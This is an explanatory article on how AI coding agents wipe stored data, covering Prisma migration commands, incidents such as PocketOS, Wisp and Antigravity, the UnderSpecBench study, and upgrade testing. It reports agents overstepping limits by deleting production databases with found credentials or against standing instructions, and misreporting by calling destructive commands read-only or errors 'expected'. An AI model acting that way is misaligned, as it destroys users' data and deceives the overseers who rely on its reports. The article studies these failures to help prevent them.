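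Madden argues that agents try to get a successful exit, so they do what the error text suggests. Madden is selling a safer tool, and the explanation can't hold in every case, since an agent can also stop and ask. But an agent can easily repeat the command with the flag. Prisma then rebuilds all the tables, and the command exits with code zero. The new column exists and the tests pass, but the 10,000 accounts are gone because the connection string in `.env` belonged to the live database.

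Since August 2025 Prisma has required a person's consent when it detects a coding agent attempting a forced reset, as Prisma (2025) announced. That closes one route. A more careful agent might not attempt a reset at all, and might turn instead to `prisma migrate diff`, which *Understanding Migrations* recommends for resolving drift. This command compares two schemas and reports the differences. If one of the two is the project's migrations folder, however, Prisma has to replay the migrations somewhere, and it needs a shadow database. For the recipe app the fatal version would be:

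```
prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$DATABASE_URL" --shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"
```

Prisma's `migrate diff` command only reads the database at the first address it is given, but it empties the database at the second. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* observes that the word "diff" implies comparison, not change.

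### Live databases used as shadow databases

In late July 2026, a developer's live Supabase database lost all 22 of its tables in this way. *Incident 1676* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, dates the loss to 28 July and identifies the agent as Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. According to the entry, the developer had given the agent production access to repair the schema of a personal project.

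A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives more detail. Its title quotes the agent's message that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and had let the agent read the code, run commands and fix schema and content problems by itself. About ten minutes into the session, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow database. Prisma wiped the database and started to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder.

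The wipe removed almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the old migrations had never included them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and data that had survived elsewhere, but still had to rework the site and refill the database. Neither account includes a count of what stayed lost or separates the tool entries from the reviews, which the developer could not rewrite without the users.

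The only source for this case is the developer's own Reddit post. It is one of three reports listed in the AI Incident Database, and the other two retell it, as does Antipov. The details of the command, the extent of the loss and the recovery therefore all come from the developer. The account is believable because Prisma documents the same mechanism, and replaying old migrations would leave those two tables missing.

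Wisp, a company that makes a blog management system, had already published a very similar case with better evidence. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces the loss of Wisp's production database to Claude Code. The agent was working in a spare copy of the project's files, where somebody had left a `.env` file after an earlier debugging session. The file held credentials that gave full control of production. The agent ran `migrate diff` with the production address for both database arguments.

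Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, and Wisp found this one among nearly 2,000. Shortly before running the command, the agent wrote that it would make "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy". Wisp concludes that the agent believed the command was safe. A transcript cannot quite prove that, but the agent called the check read-only before running it, so the description was not an excuse made up later.

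The database's records matched the transcript. PostgreSQL's statistics showed that the tables were new, whereas a mass deletion would have left the old tables in place with a high count of deleted rows. Tables that Prisma did not manage were intact. The command ran at 14:32:39 UTC, according to the transcript, and the oldest account in the new `User` table was created 72 seconds later. Because Prisma had rebuilt the tables, the app kept running, and people who logged in got new, empty accounts. This case also has a single source, which advertises its product in the same article, but the transcript and the database are separate, matching records.

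People make the same mistake when they run the command themselves. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, posted on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes losing a live business's data after passing the production address to `migrate diff` as the shadow database URL. The database had 66 migrations, so this was not a small first project. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) reports that another customer lost about nine months of task records through the same option. Neither post mentions an agent, although bushmasterhtps does not say who or what ran the command. Neither customer had a backup, and Railway could not restore the data. Each case again rests on one person's report.

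### Forced pushes and a failed repair

The best-known case of a small request causing major data loss is issue 36183 in Claude Code's public tracker. According to Madden, someone asked for one new schema field, and the agent took more drastic action after a schema warning, deleting 87 tables from the database. The `.env` file pointed at production, and the migration tool did not check for this.

Madden does not name the exact command or say what happened to the data. Adding a field does not require dropping any tables, so a forced push of that change alone could not have removed 87 tables. Presumably the agent reset the database or pushed a schema file that omitted most of the tables. The only source for the case is the issue itself, and Madden's account of it comes from a company that presents its new product as the solution.

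Issue 27063, which two companies have retold, also involves a forced push. According to ModelsLab's *AI Coding Agents Are Gaming Benchmarks and Breaking Production* (2026), a developer was using Claude Code for a schema change and had given it access to a production database on Railway. On 19 February 2026 the agent ran `drizzle-kit push --force` in a separate terminal session. WebArt Design's *What happens when you let an AI agent loose* puts the loss at more than 60 tables, which held months of trading data, AI research results and user records. There were no automatic backups, and the developer could not recover anything.

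Both companies rely on the same bug report, so this case also has only one source. Neither explains why one push affected so many tables. The schema file may have described only some of them, since `drizzle-kit push` manages every table in the database by default. ModelsLab also lists missing safeguards, including a staging environment, but the list seems to be its own analysis and not part of the developer's report.

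A person can do as much damage with the same flags. jersonch1 (2026), in *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, was setting up a demonstration copy of a booking system for a salon business in Peru and copied a connection string that turned out to belong to production. jersonch1 then ran `prisma migrate reset --force`, followed within minutes by a push with `--accept-data-loss` and a script that wrote sample data to the database. The salon lost its customer records and all its appointments. The `--force` flag had suppressed the confirmation prompt, which would have shown the database's name and address. The prompt might not have helped much, because the production database was called `railway`, as was the one that bushmasterhtps lost. jersonch1's post is the only source for this account.

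In another case, an agent caused the drift, but the developer apparently caused the data loss while trying to repair it. The only source is the developer's request for help, and the only step it attributes to the agent, Google's Antigravity, is a database push. The developer discovered the resulting drift during later migrations and tried to reverse the push, which broke the schema. Prisma suggested a reset, but the developer refused because the database held about 800,000 records. The developer instead tried baselining, which records the existing schema as the starting point of the migration history so that nothing has to be rebuilt.

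During that work, Prisma prompted for the address of a shadow database, and the developer temporarily changed the connection settings. Soon afterwards, users reported missing tables, and all the tables turned out to be gone. The post includes neither the addresses nor the last command, so the cause can only be inferred. Most likely, Prisma used the live database as the shadow database and emptied it, as it routinely does with shadow databases. The developer tried to restore a backup from about ten o'clock that morning, but the attempt failed with an error.

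## How an agent judges whether stored data can be discarded

Before a coding agent deletes stored data, it should find out whether anyone would miss it. Deleting the recipe app's data would affect 10,000 people, while nobody would miss the data in the laptop prototype. The two projects can have the same code, schema and version number, so the agent needs other evidence to distinguish them. Much of what it finds first describes the software rather than the data.

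### Evidence about the data

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A version number such as 0.4 | The makers may still change how the code works | Whether anyone has stored anything |
| "Beta" or "prototype" in the project's description | How the makers saw the project when they wrote it | Whether people have come to rely on it since |
| "Staging" or "test" in a file, host or database name | What somebody intended the database for | What it contains now, or whether the published app uses it |
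| Row counts | Whether the database is empty, and roughly how much would go | Whether people or a script wrote the rows |
| Recent writes | Whether something is using the database now | Whether that is a person or a scheduled job; a quiet database may still hold someone's only copy |
| Deployment settings | Which database the published app connects to | Whether another program uses the same database |
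| The user's own words | What the user wants, and often who uses the app | Whether the user knows which database the agent is connected to |

Version numbers, labels and names go out of date because nobody has to change them when the first users arrive. Projects also differ in what they mean by a low version number, so version 0.x does not reliably show that the developers feel free to break old data. Specsmith's *API stability (pre-1.0)* allows breaking changes but promises explicit migration notes when certain formats change, including those of its stored records.

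The user's words are the best evidence of what the user wants, but an agent can easily read too much into them. A developer who says the recipe app is "only a beta", for example, has not agreed to lose the accounts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's commands. Under its rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of Git branches, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. The second model still let some dangerous commands through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

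A few cheap checks would settle the matter for the recipe app. The agent can first compare the host and database name in `.env` with those in the published app's settings at the hosting company. If they match, the database is live, whatever anyone has called it. The agent can then look at the contents:

```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;

SELECT count(*) FROM users;

SELECT split_part(email, '@', 2) AS domain, count(*)
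FROM users GROUP BY domain ORDER BY count(*) DESC LIMIT 10;

SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd FROM pg_stat_user_tables;

SELECT application_name, client_addr, state
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE datname = current_database();

COMMIT;
```

The first line makes PostgreSQL reject any command that would change the tables. This is safer than trusting the agent's judgment that a command only reads data, which was wrong in Wisp's case. The second query counts accounts by email provider. Scripts that generate sample accounts often use `example.com`, while thousands of addresses spread over Gmail, Outlook and small company domains usually belong to real people. Grouping the addresses also keeps them out of the agent's transcript. The third query reads PostgreSQL's running totals of inserted and updated rows. If those totals rise during an hour when the developer has not touched the app, someone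 or something else is writing to the database. The last query lists connected programs, which may include the published app's server.

These checks can show that data is in use, but rarely that it is disposable. A seasonal app may receive no writes for months, and a sample-data script can invent Gmail addresses. Unless the tables are empty, the agent needs to know where the rows came from. In *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, a Prisma guide to standing instructions for coding agents, Sundarani (2026) proposes that an agent may wipe a throwaway database it created for the current task, but needs a person's confirmation for anything else. Sundarani writes that without such a rule, agents run their experiments against whatever `DATABASE_URL` they find. Because the rule depends on the database's origin, a misleading name does not change whether the agent may wipe it.

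### A beta app loses its clients' records

In *Critical Bug Report*, guitarfire says that Google's coding agent, Antigravity, wiped the database of a small beta app while working on a login problem. The app stored its data at Supabase and had a few active clients. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, was trying to connect to Supabase to find out why admin access had failed. The connection failed, and guitarfire stopped the command, then found the whole database empty.

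When guitarfire asked what had happened, the agent said it had accidentally deleted all the tables and data while trying to reset the admin password. Guitarfire called the damage manageable because none of the clients had a project under way, but still had to recover the information by hand.

Resetting a password normally changes one value for one account, so the task gave the agent no reason to remove a table. The post does not include the command. The agent may have mistaken the beta app's data for test data, believed that its command affected only the admin account, or never considered the other data. Its explanation does not settle which, because the agent wrote it after the loss.

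Another forum user replied that the real "bug" was giving an AI enough access to drop anything in the database. guitarfire admitted not watching the agent closely at that moment. Google apologised and passed the report to its internal teams, but the thread contains no findings, and the case rests on one person's account.

### PocketOS and the word "staging"

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The software was already released, and some customers had subscribed for five years. The case is still relevant because an agent working on a task in the staging environment deleted the production database.

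In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane identifies the agent as Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found credentials that did not match. It decided, without being asked, to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses and did not know the token could also delete storage.

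The agent sent Railway one request containing the `volumeDelete` instruction and the volume's ID. Railway carried it out at once, and within nine seconds the production database and the backups stored in the same volume were gone. Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

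The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though accounts differ on the date. Crane, writing on the Saturday, says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before the incident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* shows Crane's post dated 25 April, which is probably why *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* gives that as the day of the deletion. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case under 27 April in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

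The case became famous for what Crane calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules it was given. Most accounts of the incident repeat the agent's explanation as the cause.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. When asked to explain itself, a language model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which here included the command, its result and Crane's question. The answer may be right, but the model could have written much the same thing even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution because the chatbot itself reported some of the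 details. Members of the FreeBSD forum argued over the word "confessed" in a thread that borrowed Crane's headline, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One wrote that a token-predicting model cannot confess anything, and another thought the word was accurate enough for a list of the rules the agent had broken.

The request itself is firmer evidence. It contains a volume ID but no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging. Railway published the same request and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Querying which environments used that volume would probably have prevented the loss.

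Railway's explanation is that agents do not reliably know what environment names mean. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that people understand the difference between the two environments even if the API treats them the same, but agents often miss it. This is plausible, but Railway also had a reason to emphasise the agent's part, because its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion while the API the agent used gave them no time at all. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

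Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of error, and both seem to be present here. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming a shared resource is only for testing. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and searched settings files for other tokens, and another that attempted migrations on a production database.

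In a third report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the PostgreSQL service and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups of a production database, and set up a new, empty database. In all three cases the agent was dealing with a failed connection or login. An agent that cannot log in to a database cannot count its rows, so it may have to rely on names and guesses. Starting with a new, empty database also often makes a connection error go away.

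### A test of agents with incomplete instructions

Incident reports cannot show how often agents guess wrongly, because nobody reports the guesses that turn out well. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It contains 69 families of maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches, clearing caches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction varies, in three respects:

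- **Intent** has four levels. The clearest instruction states exactly what to do, and the others leave out more and more of the context.
- **Target** has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several things.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect others and could not be undone.

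That makes 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. The agents ran in isolated containers, with no one to approve their commands. Afterwards, a script compared the system with its earlier state. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent took the correct action and no other.

The researchers tested three models in three agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, which works with models from different companies.

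| Agent program and model | Safe success | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs in which it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
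| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The paper's headline figure is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, they crossed one in 27.0% to 46.3%. The models differed more in how often they acted than in how well they guessed. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked, so it had both the most safe successes and the most boundary crossings.

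Naming the target made by far the biggest difference. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction fully identified the target, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Clear intent helped less, raising the rate of safe successes from 29.4% at the vaguest level to 50.9% at the clearest. Signs that a mistake would do wide damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. This is discouraging for the recipe app because it suggests that an agent can read the word "production" and still be no more careful.

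Ji and colleagues also recommend agent programs with a built-in way to ask the user questions, because Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. However, the model overstepped in about a third of all runs in both programs, so their figures do not show that asking prevented mistakes. The extra questions in Codex replaced dry runs and safe successes rather than wrong actions. The benchmark doesn't yet give credit for a sensible question, so it may undervalue asking. The experiment did not cover the paper's other proposals, such as training models to hold back and blocking dangerous commands at the operating-system level.

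The percentages are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, since two of the three models are small and old. None of the 69 task families is a schema migration. Each task has only one correct action, so a defensible alternative counts as an error. The comparison between clear and vague targets is more likely to carry over, because an agent cannot tell which of several old tables the user means if nothing in the project distinguishes them.

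### "No backward compatibility needed"

Many developers have the opposite complaint, that agents are too careful to keep code backward compatible, meaning able to work with older programs, settings or data. If the developer of the laptop prototype asks an agent to rename a column, a cautious agent may leave a function that accepts both names, an alias for the old name and tests for each. No user has data in the old form, so this code is unnecessary, and developers will have to read through it until someone removes it.

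By default, the software project Mission forbids aliases and other code that tolerates old formats. An agent that changes a schema must remove the old form in the same change. The project's reason is that allowing two forms at once causes obscure errors later, which seems plausible because it can be hard to tell which of two nearly identical fields an app uses. The rule covers stored data as well as code, and the program must fail with a visible error when it encounters an obsolete form. Exceptions need an explicit request from a human maintainer and a written record.

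Model makers have given similar advice. A copy of Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to use backwards-compatibility shims (small pieces of code that let old and new parts work together) "when you can just change the code". The version in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* no longer has that sentence, but still warns against fallbacks for situations that cannot occur and against designing for hypothetical needs. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* is more protective of existing behaviour, telling the model to preserve what other code relies on unless the task requires a change.

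This is good advice for code, but it becomes risky when an instruction covers both code and stored data. For example, the *AGENTS.md* of a project in early alpha allows agents to "break old saves, internal APIs, module layouts" and tells them not to add compatibility shims or migration layers unless the task asks for them. Module layouts can be restored from Git, but saves are usually users' own work. The maintainers may mean exactly what they wrote, and may have warned their testers. But a developer who copied these lines into the recipe app to keep the code tidy would also be allowing the agent to break the recipes.

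An agent could make the same mistake without any mention of saves. Suppose the recipe app's developer writes: "We're in beta, no backward compatibility needed. Rename `body` to `instructions`." One way to comply is to update every use of the name in the code and run this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes RENAME COLUMN body TO instructions;
```

Another option is to edit the schema file, reset the database and load a few sample recipes. Both options leave the code equally clean, with no trace of the old name, but the reset deletes 85,000 recipes. The developer was talking about code that supports two versions at once. A migration is different because it converts the rows once, and after that the program only has to handle the new form.

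A developer can keep the code free of compatibility layers and still preserve every row by running one migration. These goals conflict only when converting the data takes a lot of work, for example because the old recipes are free text and the new schema requires separate ingredients. Somebody then has to decide whether the old data is worth the effort, and an agent can't infer that decision from a general remark about compatibility.

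Standing instructions also outlast the situation they describe. "No users yet" may have been true in the recipe app's first week, but the agent rereads it at the start of every session until someone deletes it. *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of an older Claude Code prompt, sensibly treats standing instructions in a project's files as advance permission, but only for the scope they state. Under that principle, "no backward compatibility needed" permits an agent to break old code but not to delete rows. Stating in the same file that existing rows must be kept would leave less room for error.

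### When a question is worth asking

When the checks leave some doubt, the agent can ask. A question costs the user some time, and a wrong deletion costs whatever it takes to replace the data. If *p* is the probability that the data is real, *L* the loss if the agent deletes it, and *c* the cost of the question, then asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

For example, an agent might be 98% sure that the data is only test material, so *p* is 2%. Replacing real data would take 200 hours, and answering the question would take one minute. The expected loss from going ahead without asking is 0.02 × 200 hours, or 4 hours, which is 240 times as long as answering the question. The break-even probability is one in 12,000, so the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure before going ahead made sense.

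For the recipe app, 200 hours is far too low. At five minutes each, retyping 85,000 recipes would take about 7,000 hours, if the users still knew what was in them. The users would have to do that work, whereas the question would take the developer only a minute. If a script can restore the laptop prototype's sample recipes in ten seconds, the agent should go ahead even if it is certain to delete them, because asking would take longer than restoring them.

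The formula assumes that the user reads the question and answers correctly, but too many questions make this less likely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

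If a question prevents the loss only with probability *q*, its expected benefit falls to *p* × *q* × *L*. In the example, the benefit is about 41 minutes early in a session, when *q* is 17%, and 12 minutes after 50 prompts, when *q* is 5%. The question is still worth asking in both cases, but the earlier prompts have reduced its benefit by more than two thirds. An agent that asks before each harmless command therefore takes up the user's time and also makes later questions less likely to prevent a loss.

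These catch rates may be too low for a developer with real users. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests. A question that states the relevant facts would probably work better than a request to approve `prisma migrate reset`. For the recipe app, the agent might ask, "This database has 10,000 accounts and the published app is using it. The reset would delete them all. Is that what you want?"

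Agents also have trouble recognising when they lack information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although asking questions improved their results by up to 74%. A later study, *Ask or Assume?* (2026), had more success with a system of several agents, which asked more questions on complex tasks than on simple ones. Both studies measured whether agents solved coding problems, where a wrong guess leads to a failed task that someone can try again.

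Current vendor prompts are meant to limit questions to the cases that matter. For work that should proceed without supervision, OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. Anthropic has a similar prompt for Claude Fable 5, and its general guide, *Prompting best practices*, includes one for Opus 4.6 that lists dropping database tables among the actions to confirm first. The guide also offers a prompt for developers who want more initiative, which tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear, and to proceed. A developer who copied only that prompt would encourage the kind of guess that UnderSpecBench measures.

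Newer models also get fewer written rules. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the text that the model receives in every session, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations might not reveal a change in how the model treats other people's data.

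A rule about destructive actions also helps only if the agent recognises the action as destructive. Wisp's agent would have had no reason to ask about a command it had just described as read-only. Often the agent can avoid the question by choosing a reversible step, such as adding a new column while keeping the old one, or building the new version in a fresh database without touching the existing one. If it has guessed wrong about the data, the recipes are still there and somebody just has some tidying up to do.

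## Bug fixes and new versions that break on existing data

An update can break the recipe app for existing users without deleting or changing their rows if the new code requires something that the old rows don't have. New accounts still work because the new code writes their data, so the failures appear only in accounts that had recipes before the update. This is called a regression, which means that something that worked before a change fails after it.

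### When new code reads old rows

Suppose version 0.5 adds the `servings` column and leaves it empty for existing recipes. The search page gets a slider for the number of servings, with 1 as its lowest setting, and the agent writes this condition:

```sql
WHERE servings >= 1
```

In SQL, comparing NULL with a number never yields true, so every recipe from before version 0.5 disappears from search. Users report that their recipes are gone, although all 85,000 are still in the table.

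A renamed status value can do more harm. Recipes have a `visibility` of `public` or `private`, and version 0.6 renames `private` to `only_me`. The new code hides only recipes marked `only_me`. Unless a migration converts the old rows, the update makes every existing private recipe public.

When a new version changes a data format, users can lose data, sometimes because of the bug fix itself. Suppose version 0.6 of a recipe app stores ingredients as a structured list, but older recipes have them as lines of text. The new code cannot read the text, so the page crashes. An agent trying to stop the crash may catch the error and return an empty list. The page then loads without ingredients, though the old text is still stored. If a user corrects the recipe's title and presses "Save", the app overwrites that text with the empty list, and the ingredients are lost. A better fix would convert the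 old text, or at least refuse to save a field that the code could not read.

Changing an encryption key or file path can also make existing data inaccessible. If the app encrypts private notes with a key from `.env`, and an agent generates a new key while setting up a server, new notes work, but the old ones, though unchanged, can't be read without the old key. Git has no copy of that key. With photos, the database may store only file names while the code supplies the folder, so an agent that changes the folder from `uploads/` to `media/` breaks every old photo link. The files are still in `uploads/`, but someone may delete that folder after noticing that no code mentions it.

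Ordinary automated tests miss all of these faults because they start from a fresh database and fill it using the current code:

```js
test("hides private recipes", async () => {
  const recipe = await createRecipe({ visibility: "only_me" });
  expect(await canView(stranger, recipe)).toBe(false);
});
```

This test passes even though every old private recipe is open to strangers. It shows only that the new code can handle rows it wrote itself. More tests of the same kind do not help, since none of them contains the value `private`.

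### A coding error mistaken for a schema fault

When a bug depends on old rows, resetting the database appears to fix it. If the agent empties the recipe app's database, the search page works because no recipes without `servings` remain. An agent may suspect the schema and rebuild the database even when the old rows have nothing to do with the error.

Per_Swede describes such a reset in *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a post on the support forum for the coding tool Cursor. An app for boat owners returned a 409 (Conflict) error when it tried to save a user's preferences. The agent read the migration file for the preferences table and found a foreign key to a table called `brands`, where it had expected `boat_brands`. It concluded that the schema was wrong and that it had to reset the database and rerun all the migrations.

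The agent carried out this reset. Per_Swede writes that it wiped both schema and data, for the second time and against standing instructions. In replies reproduced in the post, the agent also treats the data as destroyed. The post does not name the model or the command, or say whether anyone besides the developer had data in the app. The Cursor version dates from July 2025, so the case is weak evidence about current agents.

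The agent later changed its diagnosis. It said the app had tried to save text from a web address in a column that accepts only a UUID, a long unique identifier in a fixed format, so the fix belonged in the code. This may be right, but a malformed identifier would more often produce a 400 error, "Bad Request". A 409 usually means a conflict with stored data, such as a duplicate row or a reference to a row that does not exist. The agent had already misread the error once, and neither explanation has been tested. Whatever the cause, a failure to save one kind of row did not justify deleting every table.

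The agent could have built a scratch database from the project's migrations, added one test account and a few brands, and repeated the failing request there. If the request still failed, emptying the real database would not fix it. If the request succeeded, the real database's rows or schema must be different, and the agent would need that database intact to find out how.

### The error that an agent labelled "expected"

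The agent dismissed a warning in another case, the incident in SAM's journal where a migration dropped the `projects` table and so emptied at least seven others. The migration was part of a feature that let users create projects without connecting a GitHub repository. When the agent tried the feature on staging, it got an error. It wrote "expected" next to the error and merged the change, and the migration went to production.

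The project had more than 30 files of rules for its agents, including a rule called "Never Ship Broken Features", and required them to verify changes on staging. SAM concludes that automated checks work better than rules, and the project now has a script that blocks a merge if a migration drops a table whose deletion would cascade. The script would have stopped this migration but not the regressions described above, because they involve no dropped table.

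SAM also calls the staging error a signal that the agent overrode "with a story". The agent's label for the error was certainly careless, because the agent shipped a feature it had not seen working. But the error may have had nothing to do with the deleted rows. The journal does not include the error's text, and the feature began to work only after Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, was upgraded. Investigating the error might have led the agent only to Wrangler, though stopping to investigate would still have delayed the migration. To discover the cascade, the agent would have had to count the rows in the other tables before and after the migration, on a staging database with rows in those tables.

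### Databases on users' own devices

Suppose the recipe app also has an Android version that keeps recipes on the phone so people can cook without a connection. The developer cannot connect to these databases, so each migration has to ship in an update and run when the user first opens the new version. Beta testers often ignore updates for weeks, so one phone may go from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, while another goes straight from 0.3 to 0.6. Every old version still on a phone needs a migration path to the new one.

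Many Android apps use Room, Google's library for SQLite databases. Room identifies each schema by a whole number, separate from the app's version number. If the recipe app has had four schemas, the developer can write migrations from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and Room runs the ones each phone needs, in order. With *n* schemas, the developer writes *n* − 1 migrations instead of one for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible upgrades.

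The chain of migrations from the old schema to the new one must have no gaps. On Kotlin Slack, a developer describes upgrading an app from schema 2 to schema 5 with only a migration from 4 to 5. The developer had allowed Room to rebuild the database if necessary and expected it to do so up to schema 4, then run the migration, but Room did not run it.

If no migration path exists, the app normally crashes. Android Developers' *Migrate your Room database* explains that Room throws an exception unless the developer has called `fallbackToDestructiveMigration()`. With that setting, Room deletes the tables and recreates them empty. The guide recommends the setting only where losing the existing data is acceptable.

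A crash is much better for the user's data than automatic deletion. SuriDevs' *The Room Migration Mistake That Crashed Every User's App* describes a developer who added one field to a QR-code scanner, raised the schema number and crashed the app for all existing users. Their data was presumably still on their phones, where a second update with a correct migration could migrate it. A commenter on the Google Issue Tracker objects to deletion by default for this reason. If a release without its migration reaches 1,000 users overnight, their data is already gone when the developer publishes a fix in the morning.

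Room's error messages can lead an agent to the destructive setting. Infinum's *Room migrations* shows the two errors a developer sees after changing a schema. The first includes a recommendation to raise the version number. After the developer does that, the second gives two options, a migration or a call to `fallbackToDestructiveMigration`. In a bug report on the Google Issue Tracker, the message from an early version of Room also states that the call "will re-create all of the tables". The call is one line and takes less thought than writing a migration. It appears to solve the problem on an emulator with two sample recipes, but the testers lose their recipes with the next update.

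The loss can be hard to notice in an app that comes with content. CommonsWare's *Dealing With Metadata and Upgrades* explains that if the app creates its database from a bundled file, the fallback deletes the existing database and copies the file again. A recipe app with 200 starter recipes would still show those, but the 40 that the user had typed in would be gone.

The fallback suits data that the phone can download again. In the recipe app, this would include recipes already on the server, but not recipes edited offline and not yet uploaded. Room also has narrower settings that allow a rebuild only from particular old schemas or only when a user returns to an older version of the app. The developer could use the first setting for a schema that existed only on the laptop.

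Self-hosted server software has the same problem, and some developers deal with it before their first release. Extra Codeowners, a service that evaluates GitHub pull requests, has not yet released version 0.1.0, and databases from its earlier builds have no migration history. Its *Database upgrade notes* describe a one-time command that adopts such a database, so early users don't have to start again. The command works only if the tables, columns, types, indexes and constraints exactly match the first recorded schema, and the operator must have verified a backup. If the command refuses a database, it leaves the data unchanged, and the operator needs a separate recovery plan for that database.

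### An upgrade test for the recipe app

Before releasing version 0.6, the recipe app's developer can test it on databases from versions 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. This is worthwhile even for the server, which has only one live database, because that database still contains rows that version 0.3 wrote and the developer may need to restore a backup from that time.

To make the first saved database, the developer or the agent checks out version 0.3 from Git, runs it with an empty database, and enters five accounts and twelve recipes through the app. The data should be made up so that it can go into Git, and it should include awkward cases: a very long title, a recipe without an owner, a private recipe, a photo and an encrypted note. Entering the data through the old app matters because rows written by hand now would reflect current assumptions about what the old version stored. The developer or the agent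 then saves the database to a file with PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` command and keeps copies of the photo and the test encryption key with it. Repeating these steps for versions 0.4 and 0.5 produces the other two files.

This script upgrades each of them:

```sh
set -e
export DATABASE_URL=postgresql://localhost/upgrade_test
for v in 0.3 0.4 0.5; do
  dropdb -h localhost --if-exists upgrade_test
  createdb -h localhost upgrade_test
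  psql -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 -d "$DATABASE_URL" -f "saved/$v.sql"
  npm run migrate
  npm run check-upgrade
done
```

The last two commands are placeholders for the project's own migration tool and its checks. Each saved file includes the tool's record of past migrations, so the tool runs only the ones not yet applied. The script sets the database address itself because the address in `.env` points to the live database.

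| Check after each upgrade | Expected result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Count the accounts and recipes | 5 and 12 | A copying query that omits recipes without an owner |
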